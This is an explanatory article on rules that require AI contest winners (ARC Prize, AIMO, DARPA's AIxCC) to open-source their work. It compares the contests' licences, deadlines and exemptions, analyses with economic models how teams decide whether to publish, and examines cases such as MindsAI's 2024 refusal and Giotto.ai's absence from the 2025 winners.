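# Open-source release requirements for AI prize winners

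## What a release requirement is and why organisers use one

A release requirement is a contest rule that winners must publish their work to receive the prize money. Several of the largest prizes in artificial intelligence have one, including the ARC Prize for abstract reasoning, the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a software-security contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). If the top-ranked team accepts the money, anyone may download and reuse its program, including rival teams. If the team would rather sell the program or build a company on it, it can decline to publish, and the prize goes to the highest-ranked team that is willing to publish.

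### What there is to publish

A team can release some parts of an AI entry and hold back others. The minimum is a paper or write-up describing the idea. A competent reader can rebuild the system from that, but has to redo the engineering, and whether the copy works often depends on small choices that nobody wrote down. Releasing the code removes most of this work, because others can run the same procedure, see exactly what it does, and change it.

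Code alone may not be enough to reproduce a system that learns. Training code turns data into a model, so nobody can repeat the training without the data, and even with the data the computing may cost too much. Releasing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, spares others that expense. Anyone who downloads them can run the model the same day and retrain it cheaply for another purpose. But the weights contain little information about how the model was made. Training data help with that, and they also let other people train a different and perhaps better model, or check whether the training set contained test problems.

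*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school pupils. It lists what was released: two trained versions of the model, the training data, the code for training and running it, and the solutions submitted. Few releases go that far. Developers often publish "open weights" but keep the training data private. When AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest only for "fully open" language models, it allowed entrants to build on only three model families: OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus. The distinction matters for prize winners because most of them build on somebody else's model. The top three entries at the first 2026 milestone of the ARC Prize's newest track all ran Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma (ARC Prize, 2026). Their developers could publish all their own work,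 and still nobody outside those two companies could rebuild the underlying model.

Published code also needs a licence, because code on a public web page remains under copyright. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share the code. A public-domain-equivalent licence, such as CC0 or MIT-0, also removes the need to credit the author, and the ARC Prize asks for one of these. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* shows how outsiders can build on a full release. Case and Danger wrote a puzzle solver without any neural network, which scored 13.33% on a public set of ARC puzzles, then combined it with NVARC, the previous year's leading neural entry. The combined solver scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

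### How a Kaggle-style contest runs

The ARC Prize and AIMO contests run on Kaggle, which Google owns (*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, 2025). A sponsor posts a task, some sample data and a scoring formula. Teams submit entries for weeks or months, and Kaggle scores each one automatically and posts the score on a public leaderboard. The final ranking is based on a separate set of problems, the private evaluation set, which contestants never see.

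Organisers use the second set because a team that submits repeatedly can fit its entry to the quirks of the public leaderboard. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the public and private rankings can differ. In that contest, 3,614 teams predicted the energy use of buildings. They trained on meter readings from 2016, and their predictions were scored on 2017 data for the public leaderboard and 2018 data for the private one. The teams that finished first, second and third were 14th, 12th and 44th on the public leaderboard.

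Entrants in the energy contest submitted predictions, whereas those in the ARC Prize and AIMO submit the program itself, which Kaggle runs on its own machines with no internet connection. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ARC entry in 2024 had one graphics processor and less than twelve hours for 100 hidden puzzles. Because an entry cannot call a commercial model over the internet, the winning entry is a self-contained package that its makers can hand over. But Kaggle does not show the program to the other contestants, and they can learn almost nothing about the method from a top score alone, so a sponsor that wants the method to become public needs a separate rule.

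### The three contests

All three contests are capability prizes: they reward making AI systems better at a task.

The ARC Prize belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by Mike Knoop of the software company Zapier and the AI researcher François Chollet, according to ARC Prize. Each of its classic puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and draw the missing grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to be easy for people and impossible to prepare for. The first edition ran from June to November 2024 and offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%, plus $125,000 in smaller prizes. No team reached the target. The 2025 edition moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. For 2026, ARC Prize offered $2 million across ARC-AGI-2, a prize for papers, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small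 video games whose aim the player has to discover. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the results of 4 December: 8,466 teams entered the two Kaggle contests, four passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the organisers awarded nearly $1 million. Yi-Chia Chen won the Grand Prize with a score of 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

The AIMO Prize is a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets set up in November 2023. Half of it will go to the first AI model to perform at IMO gold-medal standard in an approved contest, according to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*. Smaller "progress prizes" lead up to that. The first ran from April to June 2024 on problems below olympiad difficulty. AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* lists a pool of $1.048 million, with $253,952 for the top five teams and the rest for any team that solved 47 of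 50 problems on both leaderboards. The winner released its model, its training scripts and a dataset of more than 800,000 problems with solutions, according to AIMO Prize's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. By the third progress prize, the sums had grown to $270,000 for first place and $1,589,248 for solving 47 of 50, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, a post by Deleted User 968128 (2025) on a mathematicians' forum. The "fully open" contest of June 2026 returned to the olympiad format, with six problems and experts grading the proofs.

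AIxCC was a government programme run outside Kaggle. Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), software that finds and patches vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA tested these systems on challenges that its experts modelled on real open-source programs. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set the semifinal for August 2024 and the final for August 2025, both at the hacker conference DEF CON. The planned prizes totalled $29.5 million: $1 million each for up to seven small businesses with a promising concept paper, $2 million each for up to seven semifinal winners, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three in the final. The release requirement covered the semifinal and final prizes but not the concept-paper prizes.

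### The organisers' reasons

Anyone may use the ARC Prize's public puzzles and leaderboards without obligation. A team that wants official scores on the hidden problems, publicity and a chance at the prize money must share its solution openly in return, a requirement ARC Prize calls "central to the spirit of the ARC Prize". The stated purpose is to make the best solutions available to every researcher in the field.

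Chollet and colleagues add that industry laboratories no longer publish most of their frontier research, and that the prize exists partly to pay for the sharing that has stopped. A laboratory's closed model does not earn the prize money, however good it is. Faisal reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special adapter, while the best contest entry scored 72.56% and the $700,000 Grand Prize for that track stayed unclaimed.

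AIMO states the same priority in its goal, which is a *publicly shared* model capable of winning a gold medal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had models at gold-medal level in 2025, but neither company published its model. The publicly shared model that AIMO had offered to pay for therefore still did not exist.

Reproducibility is the other reason organisers commonly give. ARC Prize pays only for entries that other people can run again, which guards against scores that rest on luck, leaked test data or a trick that works on only one set of problems. This is a good reason to have somebody inspect the winning code, but a weaker reason to publish it, because an organiser could verify a result in confidence. Kaggle already runs the entries, and the reviewers who handled AIxCC submissions had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Full publication therefore has to be justified by what other people will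 do with the work.

The case for requiring release is fairly concrete for AIxCC. DARPA notes that most software is open source, often written by volunteers, and that such code makes up most of what runs on American critical infrastructure, including the electricity and telecommunications sectors. Volunteers seldom have a budget for commercial security products, but they might use a vulnerability finder they can download for free.

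### Prizes against patents

Economists worked out the general form of this argument long before AI contests existed. Knowledge is expensive to produce but nearly free to copy, so an inventor cannot recover the expense if anyone may copy it at once. A patent restricts copying, but then some people who could have used the knowledge will not get it.

Suppose 100 people have a use for a program, and its worth to them ranges evenly from nothing to $100, so universal use would be worth about $5,000. Copies cost nothing to make. A patent holder earns the most by charging $50, which brings in $2,500 from fifty buyers. The other fifty people would have gained about $25 each from the program, and nobody, including the inventor, gets that $1,250. If a sponsor instead pays the inventor $2,500 and gives the program away, the inventor earns the same amount and all 100 people use the program.

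The weak point is that somebody has to know the figure of $2,500. Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts, and argues that the choice between them depends largely on who knows what. A patent's reward rises and falls with the value of the invention, so it makes use of whatever inventors know about which projects are worth pursuing. A sponsor who fixes a prize in advance has to guess that value. Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998) proposes replacing the guess with an auction for the patent. The government would use the bids to determine the patent's private value, then buy it at that price plus a markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. Most patents would then pass into the public domain, but a few, chosen at random, would go to the highest bidder to give bidders a reason to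 bid seriously.

AI contests set the prize without an auction, before anyone knows what the winning method will be. A team will disclose its method only if the prize and the reputation earned by publishing are together worth more to it than keeping the method secret. Without a prize, teams would usually keep their methods secret rather than patent them. This strengthens the case for buying, because a patent owner must describe the invention and the patent expires, while a trade secret need not be disclosed and has no expiry date. The economists' comparison also assumes that the public gets the knowledge once the sponsor has paid. Without a release requirement, a team could take the money and keep its method secret, leaving the sponsor with little more than a leaderboard score.

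### Earlier contests with the rule

Organisers had used weaker and stronger versions of the rule for years. The Netflix Prize (2006–2009) offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the company's film recommendations. Its winners had to give Netflix their code and a non-exclusive licence to their method, but they only had to describe the method publicly. The Global Learning XPRIZE, a $15 million contest for software to help children teach themselves reading, writing and arithmetic, went further and required its five finalists to publish their source code. The aim was practical use more than research, since governments and charities were to adapt the programs to other languages.

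The rule became ordinary on Kaggle. The 2019 energy contest, sponsored by ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers, paid its top five teams $25,000 in total. In return, according to Miller and colleagues, the winners had to provide working code, documentation good enough to rebuild the result, and an open-source licence. The organisers put the five solutions in a public repository, each with a short video by its makers. Contestants who were not required to release anything also shared 415 worked examples, more than 40 of them complete solutions. Few of them probably had much to lose by sharing, since the first prize was $10,000 and the methods were for forecasting meter readings.

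## What the three contests require, and when

ARC Prize, AIMO and DARPA all pay only winners who publish, but a winner of one contest may keep work private that a winner of another has to give away. For example, a company might have written a search program in 2022 and later built a contest entry around it. To collect an ARC Prize, the company must let anyone reuse the program, even without credit. It could collect a prize in DARPA's AIxCC and keep the program private, because DARPA exempted whatever existed before the contest began. The contests also differ in when teams must decide whether to publish. An ARC team decides after the contest has closed, when it knows roughly where it stands, whereas an AIxCC finalist had to agree a year before the final.

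### ARC Prize: publish, then see the score

ARC Prize requires a team's own code and methods to carry a public-domain-equivalent licence, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Other people's code and methods need only carry an open-source licence that permits public sharing, and ARC Prize gives Apache-2.0 and GPLv3 as examples. This second standard has to be looser because a team cannot relicense work whose copyright belongs to someone else. As a result, the package as a whole may come with conditions. Under GPLv3, anyone who distributes a modified version must supply the source code under the same licence. A company could therefore build a closed product on the winner's own code, but not on a GPL component that the winner had included.

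The clause covers code and methods, with no mention of weights or training data. Weights are still hard to withhold, because ARC Prize pays only for reproducible entries, and an entry that runs without internet access must include its weights. Training data are easier to withhold, since the program runs without them.

In 2024, teams had to publish their solutions only if they wanted to receive prize money. A team could see its final score before deciding whether to publish and claim the prize or keep its solution secret. MindsAI, the top scorer that year, did not publish. The organisers reversed this order for *ARC Prize 2025*, requiring each team to publish its solution before receiving its official score on the private evaluation set. They reported that score only once, after the contest had closed.

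The order matters because a team that knows its final score knows how much prize money it would give up by keeping its solution secret. In 2025, first place paid $25,000 and second place $10,000, so a team equally likely to finish first or second had an expected prize of $17,500. If that team valued secrecy at $15,000, under the 2024 order it would have published only if it finished first. Under the 2025 order it has to decide before it knows its score, and it would agree to publish wherever it finished because the expected prize is worth more than secrecy. If it valued secrecy at $20,000, it would refuse under the 2025 order, whereas under the 2024 order it would still have published if it finished first. The change therefore makes this team more likely to publish if it values secrecy at between $10,000 and $17,500, and less likely if it values secrecy at between $17,500 and $25,000. Under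 the 2025 order, a team that refuses also has no official score to advertise.

The organisers followed a similar order, on a tighter schedule, in a small contest that summer. Under the terms of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, which had a $7,500 prize pool, entries closed at 11:59 pm on 10 August 2025, and eligible teams had to make their code public the next morning (the terms give both 9 am and 10 am). The organisers would discard an entry if they could not reach its team to confirm publication. They announced the winners on 19 August. Unlike the main contest, the preview let entrants call commercial models over the internet, provided the result cost less than $1,000 to reproduce. People without an account with the model's provider might have had little use for such an agent.

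For 2026 the organisers applied the publish-first order to all three tracks. They also added milestone prizes on ARC-AGI-3 for teams that published during the contest, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

The terms for the ARC-AGI-2 track changed during the contest. In March 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $500,000 for the five best scores, including $425,000 for first place, plus a $200,000 bonus for the first eligible solution to reach 85%. The first prize depended on open-sourcing, an interview and "solution type", which ARC Prize did not explain there. A team that kept its code private was ineligible for the money but faced no other penalty under the terms.

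By June, the revised terms in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept the total at $700,000 but divided it differently. Eight teams would share $275,000 for their scores, including $75,000 for the best. Another $275,000, now called the Grand Prize, would go to the best write-up, with judges marking entries from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria. The bonus fell to $150,000. To compete for the Grand Prize, a team had to publish "all artifacts" and attach them to its write-up within seven days of the 2 November submission deadline. ARC Prize did not define the phrase, which is broad enough to include weights and perhaps training data.

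The June terms also introduced a penalty. ARC Prize would remove from the competition any prize-eligible team that did not open-source its solution. On an ordinary reading, such a team loses its place in the ranking as well as the money. That would prevent a company with a strong closed system from topping the live leaderboard, declining the prize and showing the ranking to investors. But the best team now had less money at stake. In March, a top scorer above 85% could lose up to $625,000 by refusing to open-source its solution. In June, the maximum was $500,000, and the top team could lose that much only if it had also produced the best write-up.

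Only teams in line for a prize must publish their work, so the thousands of teams ranked below them may keep theirs private. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that all of that year's winning solutions and papers are open source.

### AIMO: parameters and data as well

AIMO Prize required more for its first progress prize in 2024. To be eligible, a team had to publish its code, methodology, data and model parameters. XTX Markets listed the same requirements when it invited entries, and neither announcement specified a licence. For the prize fund as a whole, AIMO Prize says winners must have followed a "public sharing protocol" by the time they receive the money. The first contest closed on 27 June 2024, and AIMO planned to award the prizes at the IMO in July, so the winners had a few weeks at most to publish. The only stated consequence of refusing was ineligibility.

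The main difference from ARC Prize is the explicit requirement to release data. But the list covers only the team's own data, and a team may have done little or no training itself.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes such an entry to the third progress prize. It ran an unmodified copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters. Entrants had one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, five hours for 50 problems, and no access to outside services. The model's weights took up about 75 of the 80 gigabytes, and Deleted User 968128 likewise put the practical limit at roughly this model's size. Nitarach's program made eight attempts at each problem and stopped early if four gave the same answer. Otherwise it took a vote in which confident answers counted for more.

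Over 21 runs the program averaged 39.3 correct answers. Nitarach then tried about twenty changes to the prompts and settings, and none reliably improved on the original. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b cut the average to 31.0. If an entry like this won, the release requirement would give the public a prompt, a voting procedure and a way of budgeting time. OpenAI had already released the most important component, the model, and its training data would stay private.

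Other teams had more to release. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) describes a team that trained gpt-oss-120b further on problems chosen for their difficulty, then published the resulting model and the dataset.

A published entry may also do worse than its rank suggests. Nitarach's 21 runs of the same program produced scores from 34 to 42. Nakago argues that erratic programs had an advantage in this contest because only the very highest scores earned money. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submit a high-variance program, about four will reach 45, and a steadier program with a better average has almost no chance of beating all four. Anyone who downloads the winner's code is unlikely to repeat a lucky score, which weakens the claim that release makes a result reproducible, at least where the organisers rank teams on a single run. Nobody reached the 47 correct answers needed for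 the largest prize.

AIMO Prize addressed the missing training data in its "fully open" contest of June 2026, which permits only base models released with their training data as well as their weights. If a winner also publishes the team's own data, other people with enough computing power could rebuild the winning entry from scratch. However, entrants cannot use gpt-oss-120b and other popular open-weight models.

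### AIxCC: agreement in 2024, publication in 2025

DARPA asked for agreement much earlier. In return for the $2 million semifinal prize and a place in the final, each winner had to promise that, within two weeks after the final, it would publish both its semifinal CRS and the one it built for the final. DARPA (2024) repeated this condition when it announced the semifinal results. All seven finalists therefore had to publish both systems, including the four that would win no further money.

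ARC Prize buys a method already shown to work, from a team that has a good idea of its value. DARPA bought the rights to seven systems a year before anyone knew which would work best. The DARPA teams gave up the chance to hold out for more money if their system turned out to be exceptional, but rivals could not read their semifinal code for a year.

AIxCC teams had to use a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open source. That gave them more choice than ARC Prize does. DARPA's sample was the MIT licence, which, unlike MIT-0, requires users to keep the copyright notice. Teams could also have chosen GPLv3 for their own code, which would have stopped companies from selling closed versions of it.

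If a finalist missed the release deadline, DARPA could publish the system itself, since it already had the code. Finalists had to submit all the source code and artifacts needed to build and run their systems, together with a detailed plan for publication. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also required every version that ran in a round to be in a private online repository provided by the organisers, with a licence file at the top level. DARPA could not enforce the release by withholding the semifinal money, which it planned to pay a year before the release was due. A finalist that refused to release its system would be disqualified, but that threat would have mattered mainly to the top three teams, which had another $8.5 million to collect.

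DARPA let teams keep private any intellectual property that existed before the contest's kickoff in March 2024, and it did not require them to release external commercial products on which their systems relied. One of DARPA's stated objectives for the final is to "seed the next generation of software companies", and a company that had to give away its existing product to compete would probably have stayed out. But these exemptions can leave the most important part of a system unpublished. If the system in the earlier example depended mainly on the 2022 search program, the published part might be little more than the code around it.

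A small business that won the $1 million concept-paper prize but was eliminated in the semifinal did not have to release anything. But DARPA based 10% of the paper's score on its open-source strategy, in which the company had to choose an OSI-approved licence, list any parts that would be exempt and describe the risks in its plan. This let DARPA see before the semifinal how much of each system was likely to be released.

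The March 2024 rules already required teams to release their models, and the 2025 guide gave the details. A team that trained its own model had to publish the architecture, weights and configuration under a licence that let others use and reproduce the model. It also had to give the organisers access to the training data so they could repeat the training, but it did not have to publish the data. AIxCC required less than AIMO on this point. Teams also needed approval for a custom model at least seven days before a round opened. DARPA issued this version of the guide on 6 June 2025, and the scored round opened on 26 June, so teams had 13 days to adjust to any change before the approval deadline.

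DARPA first published the rules on 9 August 2023. Its change log records amendments to the open-source clause in October and December 2023 and in March 2024, all before the contest began, but does not preserve the old wording. The definition of what teams had to release seems to have stayed the same after that, since the 2025 guide repeats the March 2024 sentence word for word. DARPA could still have changed it, because the organisers had reserved the right to revise the terms at any time without notice. ARC Prize likewise awards its prizes at its own discretion and has used that discretion to change the ARC-AGI-2 track, so entrants in either contest promise to publish under terms that the organisers may change.

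The seven AIxCC finalists had promised to release their systems, and according to DARPA (2025), all seven were available under OSI-approved licences by 22 September 2025. AIxCC keeps an archive with links to the releases. It also offers the contest's challenges and testing infrastructure, so outsiders can run the systems on the problems that the teams faced. Outsiders cannot run ARC Prize entries on that contest's private puzzles.

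### What a released program needs in order to run

An ARC winner's package runs as published, since it had to work offline on Kaggle. A team that wants a language model must include one whose weights it can download. The organisers provide a template, ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle*, which runs gpt-oss-120b on the contest's hardware. They warn that the model is slow there and advise entrants to use it only at selected moments. The restriction makes the entries somewhat less capable, but anyone with similar hardware can run the winner's program years later, and no company can switch off part of it. The same is true of an AIMO entry of the kind Nitarach describes.

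A released CRS may still need a paid commercial model. For the AIxCC final, the organisers supplied keys to approved commercial models and set a spending limit for each round. If a team exceeded the limit, its later submissions earned no points. DARPA says that in the year before the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits to develop its system, or $150,000 per team. DARPA also allotted each team $100,000 for cloud computing during development. In the final, teams spent about $152 per task.

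The winners' code for calling these models is public, but the models themselves are not. Anyone who downloads such a system needs an account with the model's provider and has to pay for every run, or else has to adapt the system to an open-weight model and test whether it still works. The provider may also withdraw the version the team used, and then nobody can repeat the original result. However, users can substitute a newer commercial model and may get a better tool than the one that competed.

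The exemption for commercial products fits poorly with DARPA's reason for requiring release, since volunteers without a budget for security products are unlikely to have one for model calls. Some finalists worked on this problem themselves. Trail of Bits announced in *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) that it was preparing a version of its system, Buttercup, for ordinary hardware. Georgia Tech reports that its researchers adapted the winning system, Atlantis, to run on laptops and with flexible budgets. DARPA required none of this, but it could have asked each finalist to include a configuration that worked with an open-weight model, even if it found fewer bugs. The teams would have had some extra work, but volunteers could have used the systems without paying for each call.

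The table compares the main terms. The ARC Prize column shows the terms as of June 2026. The AIMO column shows those of the first progress prize, except for the entry on commercial models, which comes from the third.

| | ARC Prize | AIMO | AIxCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must publish** | Teams in line for a prize | Teams that want a prize | All finalists |
| **What they must publish** | Their own code and methods; "all artifacts" for the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize | Code, methodology, data and model parameters | Source code and artifacts of the semifinal and final systems, including weights of custom models but not training data |
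| **Licence** | CC0, MIT-0 or similar for their own work; any shareable open-source licence for third-party parts | None specified | Any OSI-approved licence |
| **Deadline** | Before the team sees its private score; within seven days of the close for the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize | Before AIMO awards the prize | Within two weeks of the final |
| **Exemptions** | None for the team's own work | None listed | Work from before the March 2024 kickoff; external commercial products; small-business awards |
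| **Commercial models during evaluation** | No | No | Yes, from approved providers |
| **Consequence of refusal** | No prize; on ARC-AGI-2, removal from the contest | No prize | Disqualification; DARPA may publish the system |

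## How the rule changes who enters and who accepts the prize

A release requirement can keep a good team from entering, or lead it to enter, win and turn down the money. Refusals are easy to see because the leaderboard shows a top score that received no prize. A team that never enters leaves no record unless it explains why, so most of the evidence is about teams that entered.

### A model of the decision

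Let V be the prize, and R the extra reputation a team gains by publishing. Let S be the value of secrecy to the team, perhaps because it hopes to sell the method or to use it again next year. A team that knows it has won publishes if

V + R > S.

A team that must publish before it knows the result has only a chance p of winning, so it publishes if

pV + R > S.

The ARC Prize awards V = $25,000 for the best score. If R = $10,000 and p = 0.6, a team that knows it has won will publish as long as secrecy is worth less than $25,000 + $10,000 = $35,000 to it. If the team has to publish before it knows the result, that limit falls to 0.6 × $25,000 + $10,000 = $25,000.

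Under the lower limit, the sponsor loses some winning entries but gains losing ones. A team that knows it has lost can gain only reputation by publishing, so it publishes only if secrecy is worth less than $10,000 to it. Before the result, the same team would have agreed to publish if secrecy was worth up to $25,000.

Whether the sponsor benefits depends on how much teams value secrecy. Suppose S is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $50,000. Under the older order, the team always publishes if S is in the bottom fifth of the range, and publishes 60% of the time if S is between $10,000 and $35,000, which is half the range. Overall, it publishes 50% of the time (20% + 30%). Under the publish-first order, it publishes whenever S is below $25,000, which is also 50% of the time. The two totals match for any values of V, R and p, provided that S is evenly spread and its range extends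 past V + R. The order then affects which work teams publish, but not how much. Under the publish-first order, the sponsor loses the work of some winners with valuable secrets and gains the work of some losers with less valuable ones. This is probably a bad trade for a sponsor who mainly wants the best method, and a good one for a sponsor who wants many methods to compare.

Real teams are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A doctoral student usually wants to publish anyway, so S is close to zero. For a start-up whose investors are paying for the method, S may be in the millions. $25,000 won't change either decision, so the order the organisers choose matters only to the teams in between.

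The model also simplifies R and S. In it, publishing brings losers as much reputation as it brings winners. If only winners gain any, the publish-first limit drops further, to 0.6 × $35,000 = $21,000. R also excludes reputation from the leaderboard alone, which a team gets whether or not it publishes. S can change from year to year, because a secret loses value when someone else publishes a method that works about as well.

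### MindsAI and the ARChitects

MindsAI had the best score in the 2024 ARC Prize, 55.5%, but gave up the $25,000 prize rather than publish. In the model, this means the team valued secrecy more than $25,000 plus whatever reputation it expected from publishing. Because MindsAI refused, the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%, received $25,000 instead of $10,000, Guillermo Barbadillo received $10,000 instead of $5,000, and PoohAI, which would have finished sixth, received $5,000 (ARC Prize, 2024). The organisers still spent $50,000 on top scores, but the best method they got scored two percentage points lower, a small loss only because the runner-up was so close.

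ARC Prize treated the refusal as a sign of a wider problem. It knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their plans so they could work on its puzzles, and concluded that rewarding open-source work was "not quite compatible" with such teams.

MindsAI published its solution in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* lists it in third place with 12.64%, a $5,000 prize and an honourable mention for its paper. No team was close to the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, so the most MindsAI could have hoped to win for its score was $25,000. Leaving aside the paper prizes, the extra value of secrecy over reputation must therefore have fallen from above $25,000 to below it.

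The organisers' results do not explain the change, but it has several plausible causes. The puzzles were new and harder, so a method tuned to the old ones gave less of a lead. The team's circumstances had also changed. An archived leaderboard in *ARC Prize 2025* lists it as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs", and a research laboratory may care more about publishing than a small independent team does. Other teams had also published strong versions of test-time training, a method MindsAI used too, which means briefly retraining a model on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. If the published versions changed MindsAI's mind, the release requirement influenced the team indirectly, by making its secret less valuable.

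Tufa Labs has continued to publish. It won the first milestone prize for open-source entries on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with an agent named "The Duck", according to ARC Prize. In the final ARC Prize results that December, it came first on ARC-AGI-3 and second on ARC-AGI-2.

The ARChitects, the usual example of a team that followed the rule, published their winning 2024 entry, which scored 53.5%. They also had a better model that they did not publish, which scored 56.5% in a late submission that did not count towards the contest (the ARChitects, 2025). The two best scores that year, 56.5% and 55.5%, therefore both came from systems that stayed private.

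This broke no rule, since the requirement covers only the winning entry and not later work. The secret was also fairly modest, because the method was already public and the ARChitects attribute the improvement to more data and longer training. Still, the model gave them what they call a "kickstart" for 2025. A team in this position can collect V and R for an earlier version and keep part of S by holding back the newer one. Organisers could limit this by asking for everything a team has built before the results are announced, but this would be hard to check and might put off teams that work on related products.

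Despite their head start, they finished second in the 2025 contest with 16.53%, behind NVARC, which had built on the entry they published in 2024.

### Giotto.ai

The Swiss start-up Giotto.ai led for part of the 2025 contest. The archived leaderboard shows it in first place with 27.08%, ten points ahead of the ARChitects, but it is not on the list of winners.

A poor score on the private evaluation set is an unlikely explanation. Three other teams in the archived top five won prizes, and all three scored lower on the private set. The ARChitects fell from 16.94% to 16.53%, MindsAI from 15.42% to 12.64%, and Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. If Giotto.ai's score had fallen by the same proportion as Barbadillo's, the team would have finished with about 14.8%, enough for third place. The comparison is rough because teams could change their entries after the page was archived. The ARChitects replaced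 their system, and NVARC, the eventual winner, does not appear in the archived top five.

After MindsAI refused to open-source its solution in 2024, the organisers added a note to the results saying that this made it ineligible. The 2025 table of winners has no such note about Giotto.ai. The company may also have declined to publish, or it may have missed a deadline, failed some other condition of eligibility, or had an entry that broke down in the final run.

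Giotto.ai did publish a long technical report after the contest. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland aspires to build ‘human’ artificial intelligence*, the company had not disclosed how its system worked before the contest closed and planned to publish a report when it ended. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model of about 200 million parameters, trained with the help of more than 2.3 million artificial puzzles and retrained on each new puzzle. It lists the settings used and includes tests of how much each part of the system contributes. The report is useful, but it would not satisfy the ARC Prize, which requires reproducible code. The settings call for a trained model named only "our_best_model", and a reader without that file would have to generate the puzzles and repeat the training.

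Giotto.ai had commercial reasons to value secrecy. According to its entry in the exhibitor list of the conference Applied Machine Learning Days (2025), the company develops and sells intellectual property, and it hoped to sell a new batch of assets that year for more than $100 million. The largest ARC award in 2025 was the $700,000 Grand Prize, or 0.7% of that target. If publication lowered the expected sale price by even 1%, the loss would have exceeded the Grand Prize and been many times the $25,000 award for the best score.

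However, a company can profit from publishing part of its work. *Swiss AI startup Giotto.ai seeks funding at over $1 billion valuation* (Vinn and Hu, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Giotto.ai told prospective investors it would use some of the money to open-source some of its core technology. So S was probably large for the whole system but may have been small for particular pieces.

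Vinn and Hu also report that the company, which was then trying to raise more than $200 million, cited its lead on the Kaggle leaderboard as evidence of its research ability. The live leaderboard was already useful to the company in September, two months before the contest closed and before it had to decide whether to publish. The requirement to publish first withholds only the official private score, which matters less to a company that has already shown investors its live score. Removal from the contest, the penalty ARC Prize added in June 2026, comes too late to change that. A stricter sponsor could hide each team's name on the live leaderboard until the team agrees to publish, but most entrants would then lose some publicity because of a few.

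Even a company that publishes nothing can gain from a release requirement, because it can use what earlier winners had to publish. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues say the 2024 winners strongly influenced how their system chooses among candidate answers. It checks each candidate against rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle. On their company's own 177 test puzzles, the system scored 46.1% with this check and 41.7% when it simply picked the most frequent candidate. The licence ARC Prize chose lets companies use winners' work in this way without having to share their own. The rule may therefore have drawn some commercial teams into the contest, even if they did not mean to accept the prize.

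### Teams that lose little by publishing

NVARC, which won in 2025, was also a company team. Its members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, are NVIDIA researchers (NVIDIA, 2025). The $25,000 can hardly have mattered to their employer. NVIDIA sells the chips on which other people train and run models, so a good free method probably helps its business, and keeping the method secret would have gained it little. The same reasoning may explain why Lambda, which rents out computing power, sponsored the ARChitects. Lambda gave them one to three machines throughout the 2025 contest and sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 processors for the final two weeks. The H100s provided 5,376 processor-hours, worth about $13,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour, more than the $10,000 the team won. It is unclear whether the sponsorship depended on publishing, but a team that had published a winning entry was at least attractive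 to sponsor.

The main winner in 2026 was the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit founded by the AI researcher Simon Frieder. APA-OTS's press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen competed together with the initiative, which took first place on ARC-AGI-2 and second on ARC-AGI-3, winning $442,500 in total. That much money might have persuaded even a team that valued secrecy at several hundred thousand dollars to publish, and a non-profit research group presumably values secrecy far less.

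Some people publish their work without any prize. In 2024 ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard with no prize money, on which entries could use commercial models over the internet. The top three entries, by Jeremy Berman, a group that included MIT, and Ryan Greenblatt, all came with published code and papers. In the model's terms, V was zero and R alone was larger than S. When people like these enter the main contest, they lose nothing from the release requirement, but the sponsor also gains little from it because they would have published anyway. The prize may still be worth paying, because it persuades them to spend months on this problem instead of another.

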